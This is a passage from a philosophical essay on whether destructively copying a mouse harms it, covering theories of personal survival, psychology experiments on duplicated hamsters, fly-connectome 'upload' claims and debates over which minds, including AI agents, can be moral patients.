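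Olson, McMahan and Hermida do not believe that survival requires the same matter, though this argument is strong against anyone who does. Hermida quotes Locke's remark that the identity of living creatures does not depend on "a mass of the same particles". She also discusses an imaginary cat, Bigly, so obese that surgeons can remove three quarters of its mass, mostly fat, without killing it. The passenger on the spaceship has a beating heart throughout, and each new atom joins a working animal. Halfway through the slow teletransportation, by contrast, part of a body is on Earth and part is on Titan, and neither part could keep itself alive.

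Hidalgo replies that a thing can exist in scattered pieces. His tuxedo still exists when half of it is at the dry cleaner's, and a man who loses a limb can have it sewn back on. But a tuxedo was never alive, and the man stays alive while his limb is elsewhere, whereas a mouse with half its body on Earth and half on Titan would be dead.

Unger's example of Oscar shows why the gradual and the sudden cases can differ. Inorganic parts replace Oscar's neurons over a year, so slowly that his thoughts and feelings hardly change from one day to the next. Unger thinks that Oscar survives this and could then survive a move into an inorganic body, but denies that an exact duplicate would be Oscar. These views are consistent because Oscar's mind keeps working throughout the gradual replacement, and each new part takes over one function while the rest of the brain continues to work. In case C, no part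 of the mouse's brain works alongside any part of the copy's.

### Why not any cause?

Hidalgo also considers the objection that the copy's memories have an abnormal cause, and asks why it should matter whether a cause is normal. Antibiotics were an abnormal way to survive an infection when they were new, but the patients who took them survived. He then imagines that the signal to Titan gets lost and that, at that moment, a mad scientist next door builds a person exactly like the traveller by coincidence. Hidalgo suggests that anyone who thinks the traveller survives ordinary teletransportation should think he survives this too.

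The point about antibiotics is fair if "normal" only means "usual", but there are still reasons not to accept just any cause. Gustafsson's argument starts with the sleeping pill, which causes amnesia. Suppose that what matters is a chain of memories running forward in time. If a man takes the pill, no such chain connects him in his last half-hour awake to the man who gets up the next morning. Learning that he had taken it should then be as bad for him as learning that he had taken a deadly poison, which is absurd.

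One repair is to let the chain run backwards and then forwards. The man in his last half-hour and the man who wakes up both remember the early evening, so the chain connects them through it. The same route connects the doomed mouse to its copy, back to midnight and forward again. But suppose surgeons divide a man's brain and put half into each of two bodies. The resulting men, whom Gustafsson calls Lefty and Righty, both live for many years. Lefty is connected to Righty in old age in the same way, through their shared past. If that connection were enough, Lefty would have reason to care about Righty's old age as he cares about his own, and Gustafsson thinks he plainly has no such reason.

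Another repair is to count lasting beliefs and desires as connections, as well as memories. That gives the man who took the pill plenty of direct links to the next morning. However, if these links can have any cause, Lefty can acquire them by publishing a philosophy paper that persuades Righty, and persuading somebody else is not a way to survive. Gustafsson concludes that a plausible version of the theory has to require the same continuing brain to carry the beliefs and desires. Neither the copy on Mars nor the copy in the cage meets this requirement.

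The difficulty is worse for a mouse. Suppose one mouse learns from the smell of another that a certain food is safe. Its preference for that food then comes from the other mouse, just as Righty's beliefs come from Lefty. A person has so many beliefs and desires that a few borrowed ones hardly matter, but a mouse has so few that a handful might make up a good part of its psychology. If no causal link is necessary, as in Hidalgo's coincidence, the newcomer in case B might preserve much of what the original had at stake, provided it came from the same inbred strain and grew up in the same sort of cage. It would be very surprising if a stranger's similar habits could give an animal most of what matters in survival. Because simpler minds are easier to match, it is less plausible that matching is what counts for them.

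Gustafsson admits that anyone who requires the same brain still has to explain why it is so important, and he does not explain it. He also exempts from his argument the view he favours, that what matters is the continuity of experience itself. This view applies readily to a mouse, which has experiences even if it has few beliefs. A new brain presumably starts a new stream of experience, in which case the copy would not preserve the original mouse's stream, but his argument was not meant to show that.

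Hidalgo claims only that teletransportation is as good or as bad as ordinary survival, and he accepts that this may show that ordinary survival matters less than we think. If so, the mouse loses little in case A too, and the copy has little to preserve. Otherwise, the case for the copy depends mainly on memories, plans and character, which are a mouse's weakest ties to its future. So destructive copying probably harms the mouse about as much as destroying it and leaving the cage empty.

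The table gives the mouse's loss in case C, in units, assuming a connection of 0.1 to each of its 500 days. The columns for the same animal and the same brain match because the copy is a different animal with a different brain. They would differ if a surgeon moved the mouse's brain into another body.

| Theory of harm | What matters is being the same sentient animal | What matters is having the same brain and mind | What matters is psychological continuity, however caused |
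|---|---|---|---|
| A harm must be felt (Epicurus) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Death harms only those who can care about their future (Belshaw, Velleman) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain deprivation account | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Time-relative interest account | 50 | 50 | 0 |

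## Can an onlooker judge what the victim cannot notice?

If destructive copying harms the mouse, the people present might never know. The copy has no complaint, and the owner sees a healthy animal. Because the original mouse is gone, only someone else can judge whether something bad happened to it.

### The technician and the owner

In case A, the technician who switches on the device knows something that the mouse never will. Similarly, a coroner who works out that a woman died of carbon monoxide poisoning in her sleep knows more about her death than she ever did, and her ignorance is no reason to doubt his verdict. Deferring to the mouse would also be a mistake, because the mouse made no judgement about whether it was losing anything.

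On the deprivation account, the technician needs to know how long the mouse would have lived and how good its days would have been. He can make a good estimate of how long by finding out the usual lifespan of that strain, whether this mouse is healthy and whether there is a cat about. He could reasonably be sure that the device deprived the mouse of hundreds of days. He is much less able to judge how good those days would have been, since only the mouse feels what a day in the cage is like.

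In case C, the owner who comes in the next morning has a different problem, because she sees only the copy. Suppose she cannot remember whether she set the device to run overnight, and thinks the chances are even. The mouse wakes up, stretches and goes to its usual dish. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her what to conclude:

**new odds that the device ran = old odds × (chance of this behaviour if it ran ÷ chance of this behaviour if it did not)**

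A perfect copy behaves as the original would have, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay even however long she watches. If the mouse had forgotten where its food was, she would have some reason to suspect a bad copy.

A camera above the cage would show whether the device ran, but not whether it harmed the mouse. Parfit and McMahan could agree about everything in the recording and still disagree about the harm, because they disagree about what matters in survival.

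### Pity for the dead

An onlooker who knows about the destruction may still misjudge it, because people naturally judge a misfortune by imagining that they are suffering it themselves. Lucretius warns against this in the third book of *On the Nature of Things*. He describes a man who claims to believe that death ends all feeling, but who is upset that his body will rot or be eaten by wild animals. According to Lucretius, the man pictures himself standing beside the corpse and attributes his own feelings to it, forgetting that no second self will be alive to mourn the first. Lucretius adds that if being eaten by animals is bad for a corpse, it is hard to see why being burned on a pyre or buried under a heavy load of earth should be any better.

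The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith made a similar observation part of a general account of sympathy in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought that we have no direct access to other people's feelings, so we imagine ourselves in their situation and respond to that. As a result, we sometimes feel for people what they do not feel for themselves. His example is a man who has lost his reason and may laugh and sing, unaware that anything is wrong. We pity him by imagining ourselves in his condition while keeping the judgement we would need to regret it, a combination Smith says is perhaps impossible.

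Smith thought that we pity the dead in the same way. We think it miserable to lose the sunlight, lie in a cold grave and fade from the memory of one's friends. None of this can affect the happiness of the dead, and Smith thought we pity them because we imagine our own living souls in their lifeless bodies. He still considered this illusion useful, because it makes people fear death, and that fear discourages them from injustice.

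An onlooker can easily make this mistake about the mouse. A person who imagines being in the cage tonight will probably imagine knowing about the device, and perhaps that something else will wake up in the straw tomorrow. Knowing this would be horrible for a person, but the mouse would feel none of that horror.

But Smith explains only where our pity comes from, which does not show that the dead have lost nothing. On the deprivation account, we compare two lives, and the comparison can be correct even if nobody feels the difference. The dog that missed its roast chicken was worse off whether or not anybody pitied it. The man in Lucretius is wrong to worry about his grave because its state, unlike the years he might have spent in the sun, makes no difference to either of the lives we would compare.

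This suggests that we can correct for sympathy by removing from our picture everything that would require the dead to be present and minding it, then seeing whether anything is left. In the mouse's case, this removes the horror but leaves the 500 lost days. An Epicurean will still deny that losing those days is bad for the mouse, but he will have to argue for that from his premises about experience and existence, not from the fact that people pity corpses for bad reasons.

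An onlooker who relies on sympathy can also miss a loss. We are likely to pity the victim in case A because, when we see an empty cage, we can easily imagine the animal that used to be in it. In case C we see a live mouse eating, and if we imagine being that mouse we find nothing wrong, so we are unlikely to pity the victim. If McMahan is right that survival requires the same brain, the victim loses just as much in both cases.

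### A hamster in a copying machine

To find out what people assume about copied animals, the psychologists Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom used a conjuring trick to convince five- and six-year-olds that a machine had duplicated a live hamster (*Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, 2012).

Hood describes the trick in HuffPost, where he says the machine was two metal boxes covered in dials, lights and switches. The experimenter showed that both boxes were empty, put a toy in one of them and turned the machine on. A few seconds later each box contained an identical toy, and the children said without prompting that the machine had copied it. They then met the hamster and learned that it had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth, none of which they could see. The hamster also acquired three memories when it heard the child's name, saw a drawing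 the child had made and was tickled. After the machine ran again and a second hamster appeared, the experimenter asked which of these bodily traits and memories each hamster had.

Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early* reports that in the first study, most children thought the second hamster had bodily traits such as the broken tooth, while about half thought it would not share the memories. The second study compared the hamster with a digital camera, and the children thought the camera's record of events was more likely to carry over than the hamster's memories. Hood and his colleagues designed the third and fourth studies to rule out simpler explanations. In the fifth, they named the original hamster Dax, and the share of children who doubted that the memories had carried over rose to about 70 per cent.

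Hood adds that across the five studies about a third of the children said that the machine had failed and that the second hamster had none of the original's traits. They were right, since the second hamster was a littermate of the first and had never heard the child's name.

Hood and colleagues think the results fit the view that young children already distinguish some mental properties from physical ones. But the word "remember" may explain part of the pattern. Nobody can remember a tickle that never happened to them. An exact copy of the hamster would have the same trace in its brain, but a careful speaker might say that it only *seemed* to remember the tickle. The comparison with the camera does not remove this difficulty, because a copied camera contains the picture whichever camera took it.

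### Adults and the same hamster

In *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015) turned the trick into a written story for adults. Scientists scan every atom of a hamster called Jimmy and build a copy, described as 100 per cent identical. Jimmy has six bodily traits, such as a limp and a scar, and six mental ones, such as a fear of a cruel laboratory intern and vivid memories of his sister. Participants rated how far each trait applied to the copy, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

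In some versions of the story the original hamster survived, and in others the process destroyed it, as in case C. The table gives the average ratings for the hamster that came out of the machine.

| Version of the story | Participants | Bodily traits | Mental traits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original survives, both hamsters have names | 98 | 5.77 | 3.91 | 1.86 |
| Original survives, no names | 58 | 5.63 | 4.45 | 1.18 |
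| Original destroyed, copy made of new matter | 80 | 6.14 | 5.17 | 0.97 |
| The same, in a later experiment | 83 | 6.15 | 5.30 | 0.85 |
| Original taken apart and rebuilt from its own molecules | 67 | 6.47 | 6.10 | 0.37 |

The participants consistently thought that the machine copied the hamster's body better than its mind. They thought the same when the story was about a human scientist. But when it was about a robot, they thought the copy kept its programmed abilities as well as it kept its body, so distrust of the machine alone does not explain the difference.

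Rebuilding the hamster from its own molecules made the gap much smaller, and Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that people think of a mind as a kind of essence attached to the original matter. This is a poor foundation for a theory of survival, because Hidalgo's rabbits keep their fears and memories when their atoms are replaced. The idea also conflicts with the story. If Jimmy's fear of the intern depends on the structure of his brain, an exact copy is afraid of the intern too. A quarter of the 80 people who read about the destroyed original seem to have reasoned this way, since they gave the copy full marks for everything.

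The ratings also changed with things that could not have affected the copy's brain. In one experiment, 73 people had to keep a string of characters in mind while they read the story. The gap was 0.90 for those with an easy string (1234567) and 1.77 for those with a hard one (n63#m1Q). In another, the gap was 3.46 for people who had first written about a time when their intuition served them well and 1.99 for those who had written about careful reasoning. A larger repeat of that experiment found gaps of 3.39 and 2.50. An onlooker's first reaction to case C is therefore a bad guide to what the copy has kept, though a little thought seems to improve it.

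Still, people who answer this way may not really believe that minds and bodies are separate. In *How to tell a dualist?*, Berent argues that we cannot find out just by asking whether people think of the mind as purely ethereal or purely physical. She thinks our sense of self may be divided and even contradictory.

### One man on two planets

The hamster experiments were about which traits a copy has. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, asked adults whether a copy is the same individual. Philosophers usually assume that one person cannot be in two places at once, and so argue that the traveller and his copy in the Branch-Line Case must be two men. Weaver and Turri tested whether ordinary people share this assumption.

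In the first experiment, 100 people read about Derek, who has a teletransporter in his house on Earth. In one version he wants to visit his wife on Venus. In the other he also wants to visit his mother on Mars, and a figure steps out of a machine on each planet at the same moment. The house on Earth is then empty. Of those who read about two arrivals, 70 per cent said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother. Only 56 per cent ticked both planets when asked where Derek was, so some people were less sure than their first answer suggests.

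The other five experiments tried to make the answer go away:

- Surgeons put half of Derek's brain into each of two new bodies. 73 per cent still said that he hugged both women, and 51 per cent placed him in both recovery rooms.
- Derek goes to fetch either his two infant children or a shirt and a pair of trousers, one from each planet, and no other character treats the arrivals as Derek. 78 per cent said that he fetched both, and it made no difference whether he was fetching children or clothes.
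- The two figures stay for a second, an hour or a week. The length of the stay made no difference, and 80 per cent said that Derek fetched both garments.
- One figure gains five pounds during the week while the other loses five. Across this version and one in which both gained weight, 77 per cent gave the same answer.
- The story is much shorter and states the times explicitly. 70 per cent said that Derek fetched both garments, and 88 per cent agreed at least somewhat that the same person had done so.

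Weaver and Turri also mention earlier work in which Lance Rips and his colleagues asked adults to imagine a machine that makes two duplicates of an animal and destroys the original's matter. Many said that both duplicates were the original.

These results are a problem for any philosopher who relies on the claim that everyone finds it obvious that there are two men. Weaver and Turri point out that Parfit said he was interested in what we believe about such cases. On this point, he seems to have been wrong about many of us. The results also give some support to the view that the mouse in case C wakes up as its copy.

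The comfort is limited, because participants were asked who fetched the trousers and where he was, not what would be lost if one of the two figures died. Suppose the man on Mars has a fatal heart attack at the end of the week, while the man on Venus is asleep and feels nothing. Anyone who insists that there is only one man must say that Derek is both dead and alive. Many participants might then prefer to say that there were two men after all.

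They might also have meant something weaker by "the same person". The same film can be showing in two cinemas, even though a fire in one projection room would destroy only one print. If people think of Derek this way, they can consistently say that he is on both planets and that the death on Mars is a terrible loss to the man who dies there. We can't learn from these answers whether a mouse is more like the film or the print, which anyone deciding whether to copy a mouse needs to know.

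How we feel about replacing something can also have little to do with the thing itself. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* describes another trick with a copying machine, in which young children were less willing to accept an identical replacement for an object they were emotionally attached to than for a favourite toy. Replacing a blanket cannot harm it, so a child's reluctance must come from the child's attachment. The mouse's owner might refuse a copy for the same reason, and then her refusal would not be evidence that copying harms mice. If she is content with the copy, that may show only that it gives her everything she wanted from a mouse.

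### Making a map of a fly's brain

Nobody can copy a mouse, but researchers do destroy much simpler animals in order to record the structure of their nervous systems. The record is a connectome, a map of which nerve cells connect to which. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes how researchers made FlyWire, the first complete connectome of a fruit fly's brain. The main steps, including the chemical treatment that comes before the ones he describes, are:

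1. **Fixing.** Researchers remove the tissue and soak it in chemicals that bind its proteins together, so that the cells keep their shape. The tissue is dead from then on.
2. **Staining.** They add heavy metals, which make the outlines of the cells visible under an electron microscope.
3. **Slicing and imaging.** They cut the tissue into very thin slices and photograph each one at very high resolution.
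4. **Tracing.** Software follows each nerve cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. For the first version of FlyWire, the corrections took 33 person-years.

The result is a large table of numbers. Each entry, A_ij, is the number of synapses (junctions where one nerve cell affects another) from cell j to cell i. The number can be negative if cell j inhibits cell i, making it less likely to fire.

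A table of connections does nothing by itself, so researchers have to add a model of how nerve cells behave. The usual choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. It collects incoming signals, loses some of its charge all the time, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a very simple model of this kind in 2024. They gave every cell the same threshold and other settings, and took the strength of each connection straight from the table:

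**push on cell i = k × the sum, over all cells j that have just fired, of A_ij**

They found the constant k, the same for the whole brain, by trial and error. If a cell with 12 excitatory synapses onto cell i fires together with one with 5 inhibitory synapses onto it, the net push on cell i is 12k − 5k, or 7k.

The model is impressively simple, but it leaves out a great deal. Mineault points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two cells but not how strong each synapse is, how quickly it acts, or how each cell responds to electricity. Two flies with different experiences might differ in these respects.

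### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, the head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. It had connected a model based on FlyWire to a simulated fly body, and a video showed the simulated fly walking, grooming and feeding. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" and claimed that it had "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain how the company had measured this.

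He did mention some limitations. The FlyWire researchers had not scanned the fly's body, so Eon could not trace the nerve cells that move its muscles and had to connect the brain model to the body in another way. The simulated fly also could not form long-term memories.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that walking and grooming were routines already built into the virtual body, and the brain model only turned them on and off. If the brain model sent a badly timed signal, the body would still produce a neat step, so a viewer could not tell whether the model was any good. The glowing nerve cells shown next to the fly in the video came from a separate model of the fly's visual system, which did not describe the brain of any particular fly. Other researchers had built that model from a general template and trained it on a task.

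The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* gives a slightly different account, in which Eon used machine learning to train the simulated fly to walk. In either case, the walking did not come from the wiring alone. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

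### A worm drives a fly

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) illustrated the criticism by using the connectome of *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 nerve cells, to drive a simulated fly's body. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has nerve cells.

The system worked as a loop. In the fly's body, 148 sensors measured the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. Brunton and colleagues mixed these signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory cells, regardless of what those cells detect in a real worm. The signals then passed through the worm's wiring, which the team left unchanged. Another artificial network converted the activity of the worm's motor cells into forces on the 42 moving parts of the fly's legs. The team trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, until the legs moved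 like those of real flies.

The resulting fly walked very realistically, although nothing about its brain came from a fly. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the model is biologically meaningless, because all the learning took place in the translator. They think a randomly wired network would have done just as well as the worm's.

They did not run that test, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to. Other reviewers wondered whether the worm's wiring had contributed something, since wriggling and walking are both rhythmic. That would make the sphinx less meaningless than Brunton and colleagues claim, but it would hardly help Eon, because if a worm's rhythm is enough to make a fly's body walk, the walking is no evidence of a fly's brain.

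Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was absurd. One reviewer raised the harder question of how they could have told from the results whether the model was any good if they had used a fly's brain and connected its senses properly. This is similar to the problem of the mouse's owner, who cannot tell from breakfast whether the device ran. The Carboncopies Foundation recommends checking whether the simulated cells fire in the same patterns as those of a living fly. That would be a much better test than watching the model walk, but flies' brains are so alike that a model could pass it and still be only a good model of flies in general.

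To show that they had copied a particular fly, researchers would need to find something in the model that only that fly had learned. They could teach a fly to avoid a certain smell before mapping its brain. If the model avoided that smell without any training, and a model of an untaught fly did not, this would be some evidence that they had preserved something of the individual. We would still face the question from case C of whether a copy that keeps the memories also keeps what the original stood to lose.

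### A fly that plays games

By September 2026 Janelia had released a map of a male fly's central nervous system, made with help from Google. Unlike FlyWire, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. This makes it easier to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body realistically.

The public took to it at once. Mineault describes videos in which the fly's wiring appears to play Beat Saber, Doom and Minecraft, or to control a robot. Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run a complete loop from sensing to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber video said he had trained his system too heavily on a single piece of music and that it could not play others, so it was barely using its visual input. Others had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, which makes the connectome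 largely irrelevant, as it was in the sphinx.

Some people felt uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that the virtual fly was undergoing torture. Andregg had shown a similar concern for the simulated fly in March, when he wrote "Now let's think about the fly" and said that Eon was working to give it a rich environment. He did not mention in his announcement that the real fly had died to supply the map. This fits Smith's account, since it is much easier to imagine oneself in the place of a fly that grooms itself on a screen than in the place of stained slices of tissue.

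Andregg also writes that a successful human upload "should feel like you". As with Parfit's replica, that feeling would not show that the original person had survived.

None of these projects came close to case C. No one has shown that the models carry the learned habits of the flies that researchers killed, and lifelike movement is not evidence that they do. If a model were a creature that could fare well or badly, it would be a new creature, as in case B. Otherwise, the mapped flies are in the position of the mouse in case A. No copy is living whatever good days they had ahead of them, if a fly can have good days.

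## What kind of mind can be a victim at all?

The researchers who mapped fruit flies' brains took something from the flies only if flies can have good experiences. It makes no sense to ask whether a stone can, and hardly anyone doubts that a mouse can. The threshold for being a moral patient, a being to which we can owe something for its own sake, lies somewhere between the two.

Philosophers have proposed several thresholds for being a victim. Each could mean that every creature that meets it can be a victim, or that no creature below it can, and these claims need different arguments. For example, showing that pain matters does not show that nothing else could.

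### Feeling good or bad

The most popular threshold is sentience. According to Monsó (2016), in *The moral dimension of pre-reflective self-awareness*, most ethicists treat it as the minimum, because what happens to a creature starts to matter to it once it can feel. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Peter Singer observed that a mouse, unlike a stone, has an interest in not being kicked along the road. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) argues that conscious suffering always goes against the sufferer's interests, and that we therefore have a duty to the sufferer to relieve it when possible.

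That argument is about suffering, and the mouse in case A does not suffer. But sentience also includes the capacity to enjoy things, and on the deprivation account, a creature that would have enjoyed its future loses something by dying. An animal that could feel pain but never pleasure would still be a moral patient, and it would be wrong to hurt it. But killing it painlessly would not deprive it of any pleasure.

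The hardest case for the claim that only sentient creatures count morally is the philosopher David Chalmers's "Vulcan", a being that is conscious and has intellectual goals but never feels pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, something other than sentience can make a creature count. But a Vulcan has a complex mental life, so the example gives little reason to think that a simple creature that feels nothing also counts.

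The philosopher Jonathan Birch turns the threshold into a practical rule in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility, and he thinks we should then discuss what precautions would be proportionate. He counts adult insects as sentience candidates.

Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) describes a richer kind of mind, the "subject of a life", which has beliefs, desires, memories, emotions and some sense of its own future. Its life goes well or badly for it, however useful it is to others. Regan used this idea to explain why it is wrong to treat humans who cannot reason about morality as mere tools, and argued that the same explanation covers many animals.

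Regan was most confident that normal mammals aged a year or more are subjects of a life. That age is an odd place to draw the line for mice, which are middle-aged at one. The hardest case for his criterion is a newborn baby, which can feel but has no sense of its future. Regan answered that being the subject of a life is enough for having rights but may not be necessary. This is sensible, but it means that his criterion cannot show that babies, young mice or flies lack rights.

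### Whose pain is it?

Perhaps sentience itself requires more than it seems to. If a pain has to be *somebody's* pain in order to hurt, a creature may need to represent itself before it can suffer. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, sets four conditions that any suffering creature must meet:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, through which it experiences some states as its own.
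- Some of those states are negative, so that it wants them to end.
- It cannot step back from them. It experiences the pain as simply real, not as something its brain is representing.

Metzinger does not require language or even beliefs. He thinks we should give moral consideration to any system that can have a conscious self-model, "however rudimentary", but he holds that a creature without one cannot suffer.

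In *Are animals persons?*, Rowlands (2016) gives a reason to think that any creature that feels pain already has the self-awareness it needs to be a victim. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Kaplan. A man sees a reflection in a shop window of someone whose trousers are on fire, and does not realise it is his own. He can sensibly ask whose trousers they are, but once he feels the burn, he cannot sensibly ask whose pain it is. Rowlands concludes that being aware of a pain as one's own is part of having the pain, rather than a further thought about it.

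He calls this pre-reflective self-awareness, as opposed to reflective self-awareness, in which a creature thinks about its own body or mind. In another of his examples, someone looking for a seat sees an empty chair as something to sit on. This depends on his having a body of roughly the right size and shape, but he need not be thinking about his body. A dog that meets another dog again may remember only that *this is familiar*, not that *I have seen this dog before*. According to Rowlands, the dog is still pre-reflectively aware of itself, because if it gained the ability to think about itself, the first memory would guarantee the second.

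That test is too easy to pass. A doorbell camera is not aware of itself, but it stores a picture of a visitor, and if we gave it the ability to think about itself, it might think "I have seen this man before". Rowlands could reply that he is only talking about conscious states, but then the test adds nothing to the requirement of consciousness.

His argument about pain has a similar weakness. A mouse cannot wonder whose pain it is feeling, but perhaps only because it cannot wonder about such things at all. A creature that cannot be mistaken about whose pain it feels may still be unaware that the pain is its own.

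The argument does show how little reflection pain requires. If a man had to think "this pain is mine" before it hurt, we would have to explain how he knew that the thought was his too. Rowlands uses this point against the idea that thoughts about one's own mental states tie a mental life together. Any such thought is another mental state, and something has to tie it to the others.

Rowlands and Metzinger may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Metzinger also holds that the sense of ownership does not involve concepts. If every unpleasant feeling comes with this sense, all sentient creatures pass his test. But if the brain has to build the self-model separately, some creature might have unpleasant states that belong to nobody. It is hard to say what that would be like, or whether such a state could still be called unpleasant.

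Monsó adds a moral conclusion to Rowlands's account, arguing that the beings with pre-reflective self-awareness are the ones that could be moral patients. She also argues that this awareness may extend as far as invertebrates. Having it is not quite the same as being sentient in the sense used here, because a creature might be conscious without anything feeling good or bad to it. Rowlands claims that many animals are persons. Steward (2016), in *Animals aren't persons*, agrees that many animals have this awareness but denies that it makes them persons. That dispute matters less here, because a mouse can have something to lose without being a person.

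If suffering and enjoyment both need a self-model, a creature without one has nothing to lose. But if the mouse passed Metzinger's test, that would not by itself show that the device harms or wrongs it, because the test is about suffering. Metzinger believes that reducing suffering is much more important than increasing happiness, and the first logical option he lists for reducing it is to kill all sentient beings painlessly and without warning. He does not recommend this, and he also describes a more moderate version that respects the right of self-conscious animals already born to go on existing. Still, the first option shows that people can agree about which creatures can suffer without settling whether a painless death deprives those creatures of anything.

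### Desires without feelings

A creature might also have something at stake without feeling anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing computer programs may be in this position. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in 2023. Each inhabitant combines a language model (a program that produces text) with files that record its goals, plans and memories. One inhabitant had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every other inhabitant, asked what they would like to do and worked their answers into its plans.

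According to a popular theory, you want something if you are disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. The party planner fits this description quite well. If getting what you want is good for you, the planner's life can go well or badly even if it feels nothing. Deleting it on 13 February would then frustrate a plan, whereas the device frustrates no plan of the sleeping mouse's. On views that hold death is bad only for those with plans, the program would have more to lose than the mouse.

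Some theories of desire do not give this result. On one theory, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when you seem to have got it, so a program that cannot feel has no desires. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* argues that the leading versions of the main theories of well-being do not imply that current AI systems can be well or badly off.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also attack the claim that only conscious beings can have welfare. They imagine a being that is physically just like a human and acts like one, but has no experiences. They then give it a single unchanging experience, a plain white visual field. This surely would not turn its satisfied desires into benefits. They think that replacing the white field with a constant mild pleasure would make no difference either, so it is hard to see why welfare should require consciousness.

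In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, a 2026 reply, Veit objects that the added pleasure has nothing to do with what the being wants. If the being felt satisfaction when it achieved its goals, we would readily agree that achieving them was good for it. The objection seems right about the example. It removes one of the better reasons for thinking that feeling isn't necessary, though it doesn't prove that feeling is.

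The two sides also disagree about sleep, which matters for case A. If only currently conscious creatures had welfare, neither a mouse nor a person in dreamless sleep would be a moral patient. Requiring only the capacity for consciousness would avoid this problem, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a being could then qualify without ever having an experience.

Veit accepts this result. He imagines scientists who copy a human being atom by atom, keep the copy frozen and kill it five years later without ever waking it. He thinks the copy obviously has the kind of existence that can go well or badly, though its welfare is zero. He allows that one might instead say that never waking it harms it. On the deprivation account, the copy could have zero welfare and still be harmed. If the owner in case C built a copy of the mouse and destroyed it an hour before it was due to wake, its welfare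 would have been zero and its loss 500 units. Many people will find it odd that an animal that never felt anything could lose so much, and on McMahan's account they could say that it had little stake in the days it lost.

Other philosophers avoid the argument about welfare. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a being without feelings could be a person if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two capacities that the philosopher John Rawls took to define a citizen. They do not think current AI systems have these capacities. A mouse does not have them either, but it could still have moral standing, because neither work makes autonomy the only basis for it.

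Even among people inclined to take digital minds seriously, it is a minority view that something can have welfare without experience. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 and asked how likely it was that a computer system could have welfare but no capacity for experience. The 50 who answered gave a median estimate of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.7 per cent. Many of their written comments suggested that they did not know the arguments well or found the question unclear.

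A simulated animal raises a simpler problem, because the animal it imitates probably does have feelings. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how we treat such simulations. He says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that we should assume an emulated animal might be as conscious as the real one and avoid causing it pain. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the tail of an emulated mouse. The principle is weaker when the simulation is less like the animal, so it offers little guidance on a program that walks like a fly but produces that movement in a way unrelated to how flies do.

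### Which animals feel anything?

Insects are the hardest test for a sentience threshold because they are so numerous and their brains are so small. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees drink sugar water from several feeders, some heated to 55°C. When all the feeders were equally sweet, the bees avoided the hot ones. When the cool feeders offered weaker sugar water, the bees used the hot ones more. A simple reflex to avoid heat would not depend on how sweet the other feeders were.

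Bees may also enjoy things. In another experiment published that year, 45 bumblebees had a clear path to their food but could turn aside to small wooden balls. They rolled the balls repeatedly without any reward, one of them 117 times. The researchers thought this looked like play. The bees may have been practising a movement they use on flowers, but play in young mammals is often practice too.

There is similar evidence about flies. In 2019 Thang Khuong and colleagues removed a leg from each of a group of fruit flies and let the wounds heal. The flies then tried to escape from temperatures that uninjured flies tolerated. In 2025 Tilman Triphan and colleagues reported that when they gave flies access to a small spinning carousel, many stayed away, but some kept coming back to ride it.

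Gibbons, Birch and others reviewed the evidence on insect pain in 2022, using eight criteria that included weighing injury against reward and having brain structures that combine different kinds of information. Adult flies met six of the criteria. Bees met fewer, but the review found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, so the difference may reflect which experiments people have tried.

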